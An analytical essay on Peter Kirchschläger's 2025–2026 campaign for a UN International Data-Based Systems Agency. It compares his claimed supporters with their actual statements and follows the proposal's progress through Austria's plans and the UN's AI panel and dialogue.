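In his article of 2025, Kirchschläger calls the Human Rights Council's resolution, the General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 and the Pact for the Future with its Compact "small steps in the right direction". A year earlier the March resolution had been a "landmark". He puts three test questions to these decisions:

- Can anyone now stop states or businesses from violating human rights?
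- Do multinational technology companies have to change business practices that violate human rights?
- Can anyone hold states or these companies accountable for violations?

He answers no each time, and he is right that none of the three decisions has such an effect by itself. He does not discuss the scientific panel, although a few pages later he explains why a body like the IPCC would achieve little.

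The test is strict. The IAEA would only partly pass, since it can report a state but could not stop North Korea, and it has no power to punish companies. The ozone treaties, Kirchschläger's other precedent, would have failed at first. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research into the ozone layer but accepted no binding cuts in the chemicals that damaged it. Two years later they built the Montreal Protocol on that convention.

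## 2025–2026: the list of supporters, and where the proposal stands

Kirchschläger thought the UN had taken only small steps, and in 2025 his headlines began to name people who he says want a larger one. In the Vienna newspaper *Der Standard* on 19 April 2025, he argued for IDA under the headline "Pope Francis, the Dalai Lama and Sam Altman agree on AI". Altman heads OpenAI. *Pope Francis, the Dalai Lama and Sam Altman agree on “AI”* (2025), a notice on the website of his university, the University of Lucerne, also lists Guterres as a supporter.

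### Children and corporate power

Four weeks later Project Syndicate published another of his articles. According to the University of Lucerne's *How Many Children Must AI Kill?* (2025), which shares the article's title, he repeated his 2024 call for global regulation and IDA. He now focused mainly on children, whereas in 2021 he had explained the problem mainly through privacy, using love letters and dinner conversations as examples. In January 2025 he had published an analysis of AI and the rights of the child in the *Berkeley Journal of International Law*. In his long article of that year, Kirchschläger lists damage to the health of children and adolescents among ten global dangers.

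He became more specific in autumn 2026. In a Kathpress interview of 6 November (*Ethiker Kirchschläger*), he spoke about people who use AI to make sexual images of children. He also said that internal discussions at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, show the company knows its platforms harm young people and does nothing about it. He favours an age limit for social media. When his book *Ethik der «KI»* ("Ethics of 'AI'") came out the same month, he called for classrooms without AI, the Austrian magazine *News* reported (Kromp 2026, *Peter G. Kirchschläger*).

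Harm to children is easier to explain to voters than the statute of a UN agency. But a parliament can set an age limit and a school authority can keep AI out of classrooms without the UN, so Kirchschläger could persuade them to do both without getting any closer to IDA.

His other theme is the power of technology companies. In the new book he calls it "Dominismus", by which he means that a few multinational companies have taken technological progress hostage and dominate how people think, feel and decide. He told Kromp that politicians who try to regulate face threats of losing visibility in search engines and on social media before an election. He also gave an economic argument for IDA, saying it would stop dominant companies from overcharging everyone else. That is the work of competition authorities, and none of the three functions he has planned for IDA covers it.

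In the same interview he complained that AI products need no market approval, although everything from yoghurt to medicines does. This is true of medicines, but in the European Union an ordinary yoghurt needs no permit of its own. The authorities approve and inspect the dairy, and the maker is responsible for what it sells. With thousands of new apps a year, this approach might be more practical than his proposal to approve each product.

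*News* explained DS, Kirchschläger's abbreviation for "data-based systems", as "digital systems". He had chosen the name for its accuracy, but it had also been misunderstood in Kyoto, where a listener heard "database".

### What the supporters asked for

Kirchschläger's 2025 article has a section titled "Broad Global Support for HRBDS and IDA", in which he names one organisation and six people. Most of them had spoken in 2023 or early 2024.

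| Supporter | What they asked for | Mention of IDA |
|---|---|---|
| The Elders, May 2023 | A treaty creating an AI safety agency | None |
| António Guterres, June and July 2023 | A UN body for AI, if member states want one | None |
| Volker Türk, July 2023 | Regulation based on human rights, and perhaps an advisory body | None |
| Mustafa Suleyman, 2023 | A monitoring body similar to the IAEA | None in the passage Kirchschläger quotes |
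| Pope Francis, January 2024 | A binding treaty on AI | None |
| Sam Altman, January 2024 | An agency like the IAEA | None known |
| The Dalai Lama, March 2025 | IDA, according to the campaign's website | Yes |

**The Elders** came closest to his plan. On 31 May 2023, they encouraged one or more countries to work through the General Assembly to have the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, draft a treaty for "a new international AI safety agency". Their models were the IAEA and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they wanted AI to comply with human rights treaties. Kirchschläger quotes the passage accurately, but he introduces it by writing that the group "endorsed the recommendations" for human rights-based systems and a global agency, which readers will take to be his own recommendations. The Elders mentioned neither him nor IDA. They cited a warning about AI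 that industry leaders had just signed, and they feared an accidental nuclear launch or an engineered pandemic as well as human rights violations.

The Elders have since asked for less. In 2024 Mary Robinson, then their chair, repeated the call for a safety body in *Mary Robinson reaffirms The Elders' call for global governance of AI*. After the UN adopted the Global Digital Compact that September, The Elders welcomed its scientific panel and global dialogue. Their current page, *Artificial Intelligence*, urges governments to work towards a "global norm-setting body", which might write rules without inspecting anyone. In 2026 they issued a call to action, *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, with AI researchers including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It calls for a more inclusive global dialogue and does not mention an agency. Kirchschläger's 2025 list gives only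 The Elders' 2023 position.

At a press briefing on 12 June 2023, **António Guterres** said he would be "favourable to the idea" of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA (*Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*). He liked the IAEA's expertise and that it has some regulatory functions, "even if limited", but said only member states could create such a body. For technology that changes quickly, he preferred codes of conduct and other "soft law", because fixed rules would soon be out of date. Kirchschläger calls such codes "the sermons". A journalist at the briefing asked about OpenAI's proposal, not IDA, and Guterres replied that the company's chief executive had recently met his senior managers.

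Five weeks later, in *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres welcomed calls "from some Member States" for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as possible models. Kirchschläger had rejected two of the three. He nevertheless writes that Guterres called for a body "like an 'International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA'", a name that does not appear in the speech. Guterres also told the Council that AI tools, unlike nuclear material, can move around the world "leaving very little trace". This is a problem for IDA because Kirchschläger relies on data traces to identify those responsible.

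**Sam Altman and Mustafa Suleyman** represent the technology industry on the list. Kirchschläger writes that Altman "called for IDA" at the World Economic Forum in January 2024. He cites an article in the Italian newspaper *La Repubblica* with a headline about the need for an agency like the one for atomic energy. In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders had described an agency that would supervise only systems above a high threshold of capability. They wanted no licences or audits for anything below it. IDA would also examine smaller products, so Altman would probably oppose most of its work.

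Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, wrote in his book *The Coming Wave* (2023) that the world urgently needs a regulator "like the International Atomic Energy Agency". In the passage Kirchschläger quotes, Suleyman wants this regulator to avoid overreach and to use broadly objective criteria for monitoring, while licensing stays at the national level. He suggests starting with an audit authority that establishes facts and does not regulate the technology directly.

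Kirchschläger's use of these two names also fits poorly with his more recent statement to Kromp that technology companies spread doomsday scenarios because it serves their business interests. Altman's case for an agency rests largely on such dangers. Someone can support a proposal for selfish reasons, but Kirchschläger does not explain why he is suspicious of the companies' warnings and not of their support for an agency.

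**Volker Türk**, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, holds a position very close to the other half of the campaign, Kirchschläger's demand for human rights-based systems. In his speech of 12 July 2023, *Artificial intelligence must be based on human rights* (Türk, 2023), he argued for building human rights into AI from the collection of data to the use of the finished system. He wanted governments to ban or suspend technology that cannot comply with human rights law, and he warned them against leaving regulation to the industry.

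Türk was much more cautious about institutions. He thought it might be worth exploring an international advisory body that would publish its findings and make recommendations. Kirchschläger describes this as a move towards "an institutional solution like the creation of" IDA, but an advisory body lacks the legal powers that he considers essential. Another campaign, the Alliance for Universal Digital Rights (AUDRi), drew a different conclusion from the same speech. Its *Statement in Support of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Call* (2023) uses the speech to support a global agreement on regulating AI. Türk's later remarks are similar to his speech. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he told UN News (2026) that AI needs human rights impact assessments throughout its design, development and use.

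**Pope Francis** used his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 to urge states to adopt a binding treaty regulating the development and use of AI. He said that international organisations could help to coordinate its enforcement, but did not propose a new organisation. Kirchschläger writes that the Pope supported the idea of "an institution enforcing the global regulation". A binding treaty may well need such an institution, but that is an inference from what Francis wrote.

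**The Dalai Lama** is the only one of the seven said to support IDA by name. The campaign announced his support on its website on 7 March 2025. According to Kirchschläger, the Dalai Lama supports IDA and human rights-based systems because they promote human rights, peace and sustainability "in the sphere of data-based systems (DS)", which is Kirchschläger's own vocabulary. A search found no confirmation outside the campaign, his articles and his university's website. The endorsement may be genuine, since public figures often approve text that someone else has drafted, but a letter or recording from the Dalai Lama's office would be much better evidence.

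### Why Kirchschläger counts them

Kirchschläger uses the name IDA almost as a general term for any UN agency modelled on the IAEA, so he treats agreement with that idea as support for IDA. He quotes several of the listed supporters at length, which lets a careful reader see what they wanted.

This has some merit, because supporters of a new institution seldom agree on its details at the start. When President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in 1953, he gave only an outline, and governments took until 1956 to agree on a statute. If IDA means an international agency for AI with some power to monitor, The Elders, Guterres, Altman and Suleyman had all spoken in favour of one by early 2024.

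But the four agree with only the part of his plan that resembles the IAEA. None of them asked for a world authority that approves products before sale, as a drug regulator does, and none credited him in the statements he quotes.

Universität Luzern's *«Wir sind ‹KI› nicht einmal egal!»*, a report on the launch of Kirchschläger's book on 30 November 2026, adds Pope Leo XIV and Microsoft founder Bill Gates to the list of supporters of both human rights-based systems and IDA. It gives no quotation or source for either. Leo had made Kirchschläger an adviser to a Vatican department in August, which shows confidence in him but not necessarily support for all his proposals.

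### The website, the network and a prize

Kirchschläger refers readers to the campaign's website, idaonline.ch, for evidence of a "growing international and interdisciplinary network of experts", but he does not say in the article how many experts belong to it or who they are. Some supporters are publicly named, including the five guests who backed the agency in Kyoto and Shamira Ahmed, who wrote the G20 brief with him. They are serious scholars and researchers, but too few to show what experts in general think.

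The proposal has also won recognition in a contest run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, which awards yearly prizes linked to the World Summit on the Information Society. The University of Lucerne entered IDA in 2024 in the category for international and regional cooperation, and ITU's *International Data-Based Systems Agency* labels it a "Champion". *Does AI help or harm?*, an account of a talk by Kirchschläger from Germany's Global Ethic Institute, calls it the "winner" among more than 1,000 entries. That overstates the result, because each category has several champions but only one winner. Even a first prize would not have committed the ITU or any government to creating the agency.

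### The search for a state

Guterres had said that only member states can create an agency, so a government willing to propose IDA would matter more than any name on the list. The university's report on the book launch says UN member states are advancing the proposal but does not name any. No state appears to have sponsored IDA publicly.

Austria has come nearest to taking up the proposal. In October 2026 its chancellor, Christian Stocker, said he wanted to bring a UN centre for AI to Vienna, where the IAEA is already based (Frings, *Kanzler möchte KI-Zentrum der UNO nach Wien holen*, 2026). Three weeks later State Secretary Alexander Pröll presented a national AI agenda that included an international AI centre in Vienna (APA-OTS, *KIPPPUNKT*, government press release, 2026).

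Kirchschläger spoke at a humanitarian congress in Vienna on 5 November, between the two announcements, but nothing connects the government's plan with his. A UN centre could be a place for research and meetings. Governments like to host international organisations, and they can offer a building much more easily than they can accept inspectors.

The opposition Greens' digital spokesman, Süleyman Zorba, replied to Stocker in APA-OTS's *Erst nationale Pflicht durch KI-Behörde erfüllen, bevor man von internationaler Kür träumt* (2026). He called Vienna a good location but said the government should first do its work at home. The Greens said it was more than a year late in providing the AI supervision that European law requires. Kirchschläger wants IDA to work alongside national authorities. If a rich country is this slow to set one up, poorer countries will probably need a lot of help before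 IDA has partners everywhere.

### The UN's panel and dialogue at work

While Kirchschläger was looking for a sponsor, the UN put into practice what the Compact had promised. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva in July 2026, where the scientific panel presented its first report, written by experts from all five UN regions. They assessed AI's opportunities, risks and effects under seven themes and warned that safeguards were not keeping up with the technology and that access to AI was unequal around the world, according to APA-OTS's *Pröll setzt sich in Genf für globale KI-Regeln ein* (2026).

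This diagnosis is useful to Kirchschläger because it comes from a body that governments created. Pröll, who represented Austria in Geneva, used it there to call for a binding international framework and argued against waiting until every effect of AI had been proved. He wanted the framework to protect children, and Austria backed a coalition for children's rights. Kirchschläger agrees with him on both points, but such a framework could leave enforcement to national authorities rather than to a UN agency.

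Neither UN body has any power of enforcement, so Kirchschläger would have to answer his three test questions with "no" again.

He does not seem to have had a role in either body. The university's report on his book launch mentions neither, and calls the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027 a "unique historic opportunity" for a state and the international community. That summit belongs to a series that began in Britain in 2023, outside the UN. After the 2024 meeting in Seoul, Robinson noted that the commitments made there were still voluntary. Switzerland, Kirchschläger's own country, will host the 2027 summit and could propose IDA to the General Assembly with or without a summit.
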